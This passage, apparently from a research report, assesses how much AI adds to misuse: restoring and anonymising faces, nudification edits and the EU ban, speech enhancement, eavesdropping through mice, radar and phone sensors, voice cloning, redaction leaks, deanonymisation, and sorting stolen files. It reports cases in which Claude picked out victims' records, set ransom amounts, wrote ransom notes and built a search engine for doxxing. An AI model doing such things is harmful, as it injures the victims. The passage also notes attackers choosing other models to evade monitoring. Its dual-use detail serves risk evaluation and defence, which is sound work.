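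Two of the four ready-made restorers they tried raised that figure, to 64.8% and 64.5%, and the other two lowered it, to 59.5% and 57.7%. Further training on artificially degraded copies of clear photos improved all four. The best reached 70.1%, though one still did worse than using no restoration. Training on real camera images usually made the results much worse, and one restorer dropped to 3.2%. Das and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to misalignment between the camera images and the clear photos paired with them for training.

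The gain to 70.1% may be overstated. The researchers say they used different people for training and testing, but they also report 130 people in the test set and folders for all 223 in the training set. The restorers may therefore have learned from other photos of the people they were tested on, which would give them information missing from the camera image. Everyone in the test was also on the list, so the study can't show how often the system would wrongly match someone who wasn't on it.

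Siddiqui and Rafi (2026), in *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)*, measured how many pictures a search must return to keep the risk of missing the right person to 5%. On security-camera faces, restoration shortened the list from about 409 pictures to 388 with an older recogniser, and from 227 to 226 with a better one. Switching to the better recogniser without restoring the faces shortened the list by 44%.

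Restoration helped far more with tilted number plates than with faces, perhaps because a good face recogniser already uses most of the information in a blurred face, so a restorer can add little and may make recognition worse. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) also warns that restored faces can look better but contain invented details that distort the person's identity.

More images of the same person can add information that restoring one image can't. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines facial features from several poor images, such as video frames, before generating a clearer face. If the random errors in the frames are independent, averaging N of them divides the error by √N, so nine frames cut it to a third. The method improved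 both recognition and image quality over earlier methods on two standard datasets. It would have done little for the video of the ICE agent, because the mask hid his face throughout.

### Why replacing a face protects better than blurring it

Generative models can also protect people in published photos, such as patients or protesters, by replacing each face with an invented one that keeps the pose and expression. Kung, Varanka and Sebe (2025), in *Reverse Personalization*, built such a method and tested it on 4,500 people from each of two datasets. Its key setting steers the image generator away from the identity in the input photo. They also tried to recover the original faces by applying the same kind of steering to the replaced faces.

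The face recogniser SwinFace re-identified 2.6% of people in the CelebA-HQ dataset from their replaced faces, and 2.3% after the attempted recovery. On the other dataset, the rate fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. A second recogniser's rates also fell on both datasets. The attempt produced new faces that were no closer to the originals.

A blurred face is calculated from the original pixels. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that with full numerical precision this calculation is one-to-one, so each blurred picture has exactly one original. A replacement face can instead have features that come from elsewhere. Many originals could then lead to the same new face, and nothing in the picture would make the right one look more likely than the others.

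*PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) describes a system that goes as far as deleting every face pixel before sending a photo to an online image generator, so the photo sent contains no information about the person's facial identity. But other parts of a photo can still identify someone, and Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that a footballer's shirt and number can do so even when a black box covers the face.

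Many replacement methods alter the original face directly, and the new face can carry traces of the old one that neither a person nor a recogniser notices. Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRO*, tested this by training an attack network on pairs of original and altered faces, then measuring how often five recognisers matched its reconstructions to the right people. For five earlier methods of this kind, the average success rate ranged from 72% to 100%, depending on the method and how strict the match had to be. For their own method, which adds noise to destroy the traces and then cleans up the picture, it was 2% to 8%.

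This attack is much stronger than the one Kung and colleagues tried. Their 2.3% figure shows that one simple way of undoing the replacement fails, but not how well a trained attack would do. A trained attack needs many originals paired with their altered versions. Someone who holds a single altered photo won't have these pairs unless they can run the same anonymising software.

Some systems deliberately make the original face recoverable. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports recovered faces close enough to the originals for face recognition systems to re-identify people. Replacing a face therefore protects better than blurring it only if the method destroys the identity information. Rosberg and colleagues note that methods which remove the face before drawing a new one protect identity strongly, because the model never receives the original face.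 However, the new face often loses the original expression and gaze.

### Sexualised edits of real photos

In the Minneapolis case, the invented part of the picture seemed to reveal who the man was, so the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with him. In sexualised edits of real photos, the real face identifies the victim and the model invents the body. Viewers may know the picture is fake and still recognise her. An edit's accuracy is the wrong measure of its harm in these cases, because the edit can humiliate the person it shows even if everything it adds is wrong.

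A photo matters most when the victim isn't famous. Kung and colleagues found that changing the weight of a name in a text prompt could alter the likeness of a celebrity, whom the model had learned during training, but had a negligible effect for someone it hadn't learned. By the same logic, a text prompt alone may produce a recognisable celebrity, but it can't reliably produce a particular classmate or colleague. A photo of that person supplies the missing likeness. An attacker could also edit the photo in Photoshop, so that should be part of the baseline for judging what AI adds, but it takes more skill.

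The chatbot Grok also produced non-consensual nudes, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the European Union's decision to act to global outrage over them in 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers non-consensual sexual and intimate content and child sexual abuse material, and began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

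Under the ban described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to deployers, meaning those who use the systems. The rule on safety measures matters for a chatbot like Grok, which has many other uses and might not be covered by a ban on purpose-built apps alone.

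*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes the law as covering realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent. A realistic image is covered even if it is inaccurate. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

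A model can't easily check consent, because neither the photo nor the request shows whether the person agreed. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Sites built for nudification have little reason to adopt either. Nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but a law that binds companies doesn't by itself take a website offline.

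A sexual image of a wholly invented adult has no identifiable victim, so it falls outside the test of identity and consent, while a separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Invented people can still be used to harm real ones, and Kung and colleagues list fake social media identities, fraud and disinformation among the risks. Those harms come from how someone uses the picture, such as deceiving a victim into sending money, whereas making and sharing a sexualised edit of a real photo is itself harmful. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release that nudification apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women".

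A generated face can resemble a real person by chance, as the Missouri gun-shop owner discovered, and a model may not need a photo to reproduce a celebrity's likeness. For most people, though, only a photo reliably ties the result to them. An evaluator who only asks a model to draw imaginary people could therefore find that it produces explicit images without learning whether it will do the same to a real person whose photo the user supplies.

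## Can AI make poor recordings usable?

An attacker may want a poor recording for its words, to eavesdrop, or for the speaker's voice, to impersonate them. AI may recover one and damage the other, or make the recording more pleasant to listen to without helping with either.

Speech enhancement software tries to turn a damaged recording into clean speech. When a microphone picks up a voice and a television together, the software estimates which part of the sound belongs to the voice. It may also have to fill in missing sound. An old phone line cuts off high frequencies that help distinguish an "s" from an "f", so software that puts them back is partly guessing which one the speaker said. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems had to correct for noise, echo, wind, missing frequencies, clipping (distortion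 from sound that is too loud for the equipment), compression and gaps from lost internet data.

As with photos, the model has to use its prior to fill in whatever the damage wiped out. *PASE* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. Linguistic hallucination changes the words, which misleads an eavesdropper. Acoustic hallucination changes the details of the sound, including those that make a voice recognisable, so it matters more to an impersonator.

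### Counting the wrong words

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words replaced, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number the speaker said. Suppose the speaker said "Meet me at the north gate at nine", which is eight words, and the transcript reads "Meet me at the gate at five tonight". The transcript leaves out "north", replaces "nine" with "five" and adds "tonight", so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%.

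Another transcript might read "Meet at north gate by nine". It leaves out two words and replaces one, so its WER is also 37.5%, but it gives the right place and time. We therefore can't tell from a WER whether an eavesdropper learned what they wanted to know.

Many studies report word accuracy instead, which is 1 − WER. It can be negative, because a transcript can contain more added words than correct ones. In one test, a recogniser got stuck repeating itself and scored −2061%.

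### When cleaning makes the transcript worse

That test comes from *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026). Twenty people transcribed noisy recordings, clean recordings, and noisy recordings processed by one of five enhancement systems. Several speech recognisers also transcribed the recordings, and another model predicted how good each one would sound on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the enhancer that was best for human transcribers (NCSN++M) and the one with the highest predicted quality (SGMSE+).

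| Recording | Predicted quality | Words right: people | Words right: QuartzNet | Words right: Parakeet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.59 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 97.0% |
| Noisy, untouched | 1.91 | 85.6% | 58.2% | 95.0% |
| Enhanced by NCSN++M | 2.80 | 81.2% | 71.2% | 89.8% |
| Enhanced by SGMSE+ | 3.46 | 69.0% | 59.7% | 73.4% |

All five enhancers raised the predicted quality but made people's transcripts worse. The pattern for SGMSE+, a generative model, resembles the one for number plates, where a generative restorer drew clean but wrong digits. Enhancement helped QuartzNet, a small recogniser that copes badly with noise, but hurt Parakeet, which was trained on about 120,000 hours of speech. De Oliveira and colleagues think enhancement probably hurts large recognisers because their training included plenty of noise but little enhanced speech, which has its own odd distortions.

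An eavesdropper could benefit from using a speech recogniser even without cleaning the audio. On the untouched noisy recordings, people got 85.6% of the words right and Parakeet got 95.0%, which is about two-thirds fewer errors. The noise in this test was at most slightly louder than the speech, though, so the result might differ for recordings in which the voice is barely audible.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, found the same thing with 500 recordings of mock medical consultations. They tested four speech recognisers on the original recordings and on nine noisy versions of each, with and without a denoiser. The denoiser made the transcripts worse for all 40 combinations of recogniser and version, raising the error rate by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With loud background noise, for example, it raised the error rate of the recogniser Whisper from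 8.8% to 25.8%. This is strong evidence against that denoiser, but they tested only one.

Other enhancers improve transcripts. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) covers speech recorded inside a noisy medical scanner. One enhancer lowered the error rate in 11 of 15 comparisons, and by an average of 1.3 points over all 15, but another raised one recogniser's error rate from 6.3% to 10.0%. In the competition that Saijo and colleagues ran, the winning system, a discriminative model, raised the share of characters a recogniser got right from 73.4% to 79.8%, and listeners preferred its output to the noisy original.

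Listeners in that competition rated a purely generative system highest, at 3.69 out of 5 against 2.13 for the noisy input, but the share of correct characters fell to 67.9%. The listeners rated only English, where accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Nearly all the loss in accuracy was in Chinese and Japanese. Japanese was missing from the training data, and accuracy in Japanese fell from 74.5% to 36.8%, with some of the output sounding like English or another European language. The listeners also had only the output to judge, so they could not penalise a wrong word that sounded natural. Rong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StuPASE*, still describe achieving high quality without hallucination as a challenge for generative enhancement.

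Speech recognisers can invent words even when a recording hasn't been cleaned, because they also rely on learned expectations about speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) documents Whisper producing text from sounds that contain no speech, more often in files longer than 30 seconds.

### Speech from indirect signals

Sound makes nearby objects vibrate, and a sensor built for another purpose may pick up the vibration. The recording this gives an attacker is very poor, but recent studies have used AI to extract words from such recordings.

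In *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2025) used a method called Mic-E-Mouse to recover speech from the tiny movements a computer mouse registers when someone talks near the desk. Sixteen volunteers could not make out any words in the raw signal or in a version cleaned with a conventional filter. After a neural network had processed selected samples, the volunteers' word error rate was 16.8%. The network therefore made most of the unintelligible speech understandable, although the samples came from a collection of spoken digits.

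A classifier choosing among the ten digits was right 62% of the time at 80 decibels, which is loud. At 60 decibels, the low end of what the study counts as typical office or home conversation, it was right 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even at 62% accuracy, the chance of getting all ten digits of a phone number right is under 1% (0.62¹⁰) if the errors are independent.

Radar can pick up the vibration of a phone's earpiece during a call. *MmWave-Whisper* (2025) reports a word accuracy of 44.7% at distances from 25 to 125 centimetres. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Basak and Gowda's *Wireless-Tap* (2025) reached up to 59% at 50 centimetres, falling to 2% at three metres. A loudspeaker vibrates more than an earpiece, and *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar! An End-to-End Eavesdropping System* (2025) reports recovering intelligible speech from one, even through a wall and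 without prior knowledge of the speaker.

In the most recent study, *Your Camera Can Hear You*, Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) used phones' own motion sensors to recover an average of 52% of the words that six recent phones played through their loudspeakers. An earlier method recovered 26% when tested on phones other than the one it was trained on. The new recogniser needed no recordings from any of the six phones, so an attacker would no longer have to study the victim's model of phone in advance.

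| Study | Signal | Possible answers | Share right | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakih and colleagues | Mouse movement | 10 digits | 62% when loud, 20% at 60 decibels | Volume, a thin desk, a mouse that stays still |
| Basak and Gowda | Earpiece vibration, by radar | 10,000 words | Up to 59% at 50 cm, 2% at 3 m | Distance |
| Ji and colleagues | Phone motion sensor | Any words | 52% | Only sound from the phone's own loudspeaker |

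The radar result at 50 centimetres is much more impressive than the mouse result, even though the percentages are similar, because choosing one of 10,000 equally likely words takes 13.3 bits of information, while choosing one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

Ji and colleagues also used a language model to correct their transcripts from the text alone, which raised word accuracy from 52% to 60%. The gain came from patterns of English the model had learned, which presumably help more with common phrases than with the names, times and amounts of money that eavesdroppers often want.

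These methods should be compared with an ordinary hidden microphone. Someone who can run software on a victim's computer may be able to switch on its microphone, which would work far better than the mouse, so the mouse study assumes a room with no recording equipment. *SuperEar* (2025) notes that radar and optical methods usually depend on a fixed object and struggle to track a moving one, while motion-sensor methods require access to the victim's device. The uplift could be large in the few places where a microphone won't work, but most eavesdroppers would probably find it more practical to use a good speech recogniser on a poor ordinary recording.

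These attacks also have fairly simple defences. Fakih and colleagues recommend vibration-absorbing mouse mats and lists of approved devices, and they informed the makers of 26 affected products. Ji and colleagues found that limiting the sensor data to 200 readings a second cut word accuracy to 2.3%, and they reported the problem to the phone makers.

### How good a sample does a voice clone need?

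A voice-cloning model takes a sample of someone speaking and produces new sentences in a similar voice. Researchers usually score the likeness by converting both voices into lists of numbers and measuring how closely the lists match.

The length of a recording is now a minor obstacle to cloning a voice. Three recent systems need seconds of speech rather than hours, though they differ in how much they gain from a longer sample. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity dropped sharply with samples under two seconds and levelled off at about four. Human listeners in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) rated similarity at 3.87 with two seconds and 4.03 with eight, with overlapping margins of error. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) found in *Alania-2* that 20 to 30 seconds worked best for their Turkish system, and that about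 two minutes of extra training on a voice raised similarity well above instant cloning.

Quality matters more. Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, analysed hundreds of thousands of cloned outputs and found that the choice of passage from a longer recording substantially changed how intelligible and natural the clone was and how much it sounded like the speaker. Someone who holds only one short clip can't choose between passages in this way.

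Cleaning a bad sample can again make the sound more pleasant but less accurate. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026), cleaning made the cloned speech clearer and reduced word errors, but the voice became less like the speaker's. The study that found the four-second plateau reports that cleaning helped with noisy amateur recordings and could slightly harm studio ones. Newer models may not need cleaning. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a system that works directly from degraded samples, with similarity scores of 76% for noisy samples and 74% for echoing ones. These were much higher than a leading competitor's scores with denoising switched on, at about the same audio quality. The system's developers treat similarity scores as a supplementary measure when the sample is damaged.

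Sarah Ezekiel's case shows that AI can help rebuild a voice from a few seconds of poor audio. She lost her speech to motor neurone disease in 2000, and the BBC's *MND left her without a voice* describes how the company Smartbox recreated her voice 25 years later. Smartbox had asked for an hour of audio, but her family found only eight seconds on an old videotape, barely audible under a blaring television. Software separated her voice from the noise, but the result was thin and had an American lilt, though she was a Londoner. A second tool, trained on thousands of voices, filled in the missing intonation.

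The American lilt must have come from the software, and we can't tell how much of the final intonation did too. Ezekiel said she couldn't really remember her old voice, and her children had never known it, so the best available evidence of fidelity is that an old friend was impressed by how realistic the recreated voice was. A fraudster with the same eight seconds of audio would find it harder to fool someone on the phone who knew the real voice well.

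### Cloned voices and invented ones

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested voice clones of 220 people, each made from two short recordings. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener said yes for 83% of pairs that matched a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% of pairs of real clips from one person and 11% of pairs from two people who sounded alike. In a separate test, listeners recognised a clone as AI-generated 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

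The listeners didn't know the speakers, so the study can't show how often a clone would fool a relative. But they were paying close attention to the voice, and someone who has just heard that their son is in trouble may not be.

A model can also invent a voice without any sample. Saygili and colleagues generated thousands from written descriptions. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared invented voices with clones and real voices by asking 50 people whether each of 120 voices was human. They judged 72% of the real voices to be human, compared with 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices. The clones were made from about four minutes of clean speech per person, so the experiment doesn't show how convincing a clone made from a poor recording would be. The researchers used different tools for the clones and the invented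 voices, which may explain part of the gap between them. They made both in 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

A voice sample is useful mainly because it lets an attacker imitate a specific person, and less because it adds realism. An invented voice is enough for a caller who pretends to work for a bank, because the victim doesn't know what the employee should sound like, but a caller who pretends to be the victim's daughter needs her voice. If she is a private person, the attacker has to get a recording of her, whereas samples of famous people are easy to find. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the audio was paid $150 for it.

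### Legitimate uses and protection

The same techniques have ordinary uses. Hearing aids reduce background noise, archives clean up old recordings, and Ezekiel's children say her new voice has brought the family closer. ElevenLabs, which made the tool that separated her voice from the television, has said it wants to give free voice clones to a million people at risk of losing their speech. However, enhancement does not always help people whose condition slurs their speech. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found that it made their speech sound better but often did not improve the transcripts, possibly because it removed cues that the speech recogniser needed.

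A rule against cloning voices from short or noisy samples would have stopped both Ezekiel and a fraudster with a clip of someone's voicemail. The two cases differ in consent, but that is as hard to check from a recording as from a photo.

Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a caller should keep them talking and ask open-ended questions, since listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the script from the effect of length. They advise listeners to ignore background noise, which many relied on although it didn't help. They also recommend inaudible watermarks in AI-generated speech, but acknowledge that scammers would move to services that don't add them.

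## What can AI add to redacted, partial or stolen documents?

A name covered by a black box may still be in the file. If it has been removed, the page layout may keep a trace of it, or only the surrounding sentences may remain. What a model can add depends on which of these is left. Stolen documents are a different case because they may be complete but far too numerous for the thief to read.

### Text that never left the file

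On December 19, 2025, the US Department of Justice (2025) told Congress in a letter that it was releasing hundreds of thousands of pages of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Readers soon found that in some documents the black boxes covered the text without removing it, so anyone could copy the hidden words and paste them into a word processor. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* reports that the newspaper tried this and easily uncovered some of the text. According to The Washington Times (2025), one affected document came from a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate.

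AI adds nothing when an attacker can recover redacted text by copying and pasting it, because the attacker can do that without AI. If an evaluator gave a model such a file and the model returned the hidden names, the result would reflect the redactor's mistake.

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, found the same mistake in 710 of roughly ten million US court documents, where it exposed 6,541 names. Two of the 11 redaction tools they tested left the text in the file. *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in*, an Associated Press story in the South China Morning Post, reports that a later batch of Epstein files left victims' names and bank account numbers uncovered.

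### Traces in the layout

Most redaction tools delete the hidden text, but the width of the gap they leave can narrow down what was there. In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "i", so only some names fit a gap of a given width. PDF files also record tiny shifts in the position of each letter. In files saved from Microsoft Word, the shifts of visible letters can depend on hidden letters earlier in the line.

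Bland and colleagues measured this leak by simulating redactions in newspaper articles. An American surname carries about 13.1 bits of uncertainty, given that some names are more common than others. In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap revealed only 2.7 of those bits. In Times New Roman without any shifts, it revealed 7.8 bits, and guessing the most common name that fit was right 28% of the time. In Calibri with the shifts from older versions of Word, the figures were 12.2 bits and 81%.

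They got much less from real documents. They found 769 vulnerable names in public records releases and inspectors' reports, and compared each with a list of about seven million candidates. Only three had a single match, and more than half had none. Names in the records releases that had any match had a median of 494 matches.

Bland and colleagues knew the true names behind two redactions in court files. One redaction had 24 matching names, and the true name was the 14th most common of them. The other had 210, and the true name was the 127th most common. Guessing the most common name would have been wrong both times, so they describe the method as ruling names out, not discovering them. As with Ben's eight possible number plates, a list may still be enough if other facts shorten it, such as that the name belongs to a member of Congress.

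Ordinary software did all of this, testing about 80,000 names a second on a laptop, so it also belongs in the baseline for judging what AI adds. The strongest defence, which the US National Security Agency recommends, is to replace the name with meaningless text before creating the PDF.

### Guessing the missing words

When the redactor has removed both the text and its traces, a language model can only guess from context. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) tested this on 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Human annotators had masked direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones, such as dates, places and jobs, which can identify someone in combination. The software searched background documents for relevant passages, and a model used them to fill each gap. The table shows how often the smaller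 of two models got the wording exactly right.

| What the software could search | Direct identifiers | Indirect identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.9% |
| Summaries and reports about cases | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Those and other unmasked rulings | 0.8% | 15.4% |
| All of these and the original ruling | 28.6% | 68.9% |

When it had the summaries, the larger model recovered more of the direct identifiers (5.7%), but like the smaller one, it recovered none from context alone. Names, like hidden faces, are hard to guess because many possibilities fit the context equally well.

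In the study, software recovered as many as 80% of masked passages in Wikipedia biographies, but only when it could search the unmasked biography. An attacker in that position already has the answer and just needs to find it. Without the original, the software filled fewer than 10% of the gaps correctly.

Filling the gaps also did little to identify the person. A separate program ranked 127 possible names for each ruling. It placed the right name in its top ten for 28.3% of the rulings when the gaps were blank, and for 32.3% after a model had filled them from context. Ten names picked at random would include the right one 7.9% of the time.

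Both models are small by today's standards, and a current model would probably do better. But the rulings are public, so the originals may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) reports that researchers in an earlier study also found a low risk for well-anonymised Swiss court rulings but acknowledged that the risk could grow.

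### Naming the author from the rest of the text

A model can identify a person without filling in the blanks if the remaining text gives enough detail. An interview with the name removed may describe an unusual research project, and a published paper on that project will list its authors.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI agent found matching papers from a distinctive method of analysis and a claim about releasing a reference resource.

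Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Its recall was therefore 27% (nine of the 33 people) and its precision 82% (nine of the 11 names). Nobody could confirm the true identities, so both figures are uncertain.

To get reliable answers, Lermen and colleagues studied people who had revealed their identities. Some users of the technology forum Hacker News link to their LinkedIn pages, which give their names and careers. The researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers, then tested whether a model could reconnect the two accounts. They also split individual Reddit users' activity in two and tried to match the halves. The older method in the table adapts a well-known attack that matched anonymous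 Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Task | Candidates | Recall | Precision | Recall of older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user | Open web | 67% | 90% | Not tested |
| Match a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's activity before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% | Near 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's film comments across forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% | 0% |

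Recall depends heavily on the amount of text. In the film test, with precision at 90%, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%.

People who link to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The older method is also a weak comparison, because it needs structured data such as ratings and works poorly on free text. It is a reasonable baseline for naming thousands of people automatically, but the baseline for pursuing one person is a human investigator, which the study didn't test. Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator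 would, and mainly make the work cheaper. The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile to run, and they estimate that the same search could take a person hours.

### Why precision matters

Suppose a manager wants to know who wrote 100 anonymous complaints about the company. A model names a different employee for each one and is right 60% of the time. Sixty people lose their anonymity, 40 who wrote nothing get the blame, and the manager can't tell the two groups apart. A wrong guess is useless to someone who wants the truth, but it can still badly harm the person it names, as the Missouri gun-shop owner found.

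As with hidden faces, precision falls further if many of the writers aren't among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

Precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of writers who are on the candidate list. Among those writers, R is the share the software names correctly, and W is the share for whom it names the wrong person. F is the share of unlisted writers for whom it names anyone.

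With 1,000 complaints, R at 45%, and W and F at 5% each, the software gives 450 right names and 50 wrong ones if every writer is on the staff list, so its precision is 90%. If only 100 of the writers are on the list, because the rest have left or never worked there, the same software gives 45 right names and 50 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 47%.

An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their method could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for that estimate is thin, because such precision would require the software to wrongly match no more than about one unlisted person in a million, and the test included only about 5,000 unlisted people. The software must therefore have matched none of them, but that result is statistically compatible with a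 true error rate of up to about 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured more directly how often models name the wrong person. They wrote 822 artificial interviews, each using public information about a real person, so they knew the right answer every time. They tested 15 set-ups of current models, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Only 18% to 45% of all the names suggested by the six strongest set-ups with web search were right, but 89% to 97% of the names that the models marked as high confidence were right. Attackers can therefore discard most of the false names, along with some correct ones, by keeping only the high-confidence names, but they have no reason to do so if they don't care whom they accuse.

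Even without web search, three models identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Models with search named the right person 91% of the time when that person appeared in the search results, so the hard part was finding the right page.

The 48% figure doesn't apply to people in general, because Wen and Li chose people who had publicly introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. When they examined all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The 3.4% figure may be too low, since it leaves out any correct match they couldn't verify.

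They also tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee. Masking names, places and similar terms lowered average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing true details with false ones lowered average accuracy to 34.2%, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered it to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

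Maier (2026) is more optimistic about medical records. In *The Text Beside the Image*, he reports that replacing identifiers in clinical text has become very safe if a hospital combines enough automatic detectors. Both results may be right, since a patient's symptoms are presumably less likely than a professional's projects to appear on a public web page.

### Stolen documents that nobody has time to read

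A thief who copies a company's files has nothing to restore or complete, but may have too many files to read, or files in a language they can't read. Using AI to sort, translate or summarise them is conversion.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it. Claude picked out identity numbers, bank details and medical records from the stolen files. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

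Claude also helped with the break-ins, so the case can't show how much the sorting alone added. The account doesn't say how much victims paid, only how much was demanded, so it is unclear whether the tailored demands worked better than crude ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases involving much more data. An espionage group with apparent links to the Russian state used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to build a search engine that combined tens of millions of records from earlier leaks with files from the activist's own break-ins. It let people search by name for individuals associated with a political movement. Matching records across leaks could reveal things about a person that no single leak contained, even though the search engine added no content to any record.

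Conversion can count as uplift because it saves time, even though it adds nothing to the documents. Suppose a thief has 200,000 documents, 20 of which are worth using, and can read one a minute. In a 40-hour week they can read 2,400, which gives them about a 21% chance of finding any of the 20. A model that flags 18 of the 20, along with 1% of the rest, leaves 2,018 to read, which takes 34 hours. Fewer than one in 100 flagged documents is useful, but the thief loses only a minute on each false alarm.

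The baseline for measuring what a model adds should include keyword search, which thieves already have. If a model finds 18 of 20 relevant documents and keyword search would have found 12 in the same time, the model adds six. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) compares models with traditional tools on the same emails. The models found passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers with higher precision and recall than the traditional tools. A model's advantage is presumably larger for material that no keyword describes, such as an embarrassing conversation, because card numbers have a fixed format that simple software can look for.

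Conversion therefore provides real uplift when the thief's obstacle was the volume of files, which matters for rules such as OpenAI's on transforming content that users supply. It adds less to extortion if the victim would pay just to keep the files private, because the thief can threaten to release them without reading them.

The threat reports can't show how common either situation is. Anthropic says it chose notable cases, not typical ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose others to avoid its monitoring. Sorting files is easy to do with another model, since a thief can run an open one on their own computer, where no developer will see it.

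## How well do models correct faulty laboratory protocols?

A laboratory protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. Unlike stolen files, which a thief can use as they are, a protocol that fails is no use to an attacker until someone finds and fixes the fault. The correction succeeds if the experiment then works.

Written instructions leave a lot out. A recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth, but a baker knows from practice how smooth dough feels and what probably went wrong when the loaf comes out flat. This kind of skill, learned by doing and rarely written down, is called tacit knowledge. Troubleshooting depends heavily on it because it means working back from a bad result to its cause.

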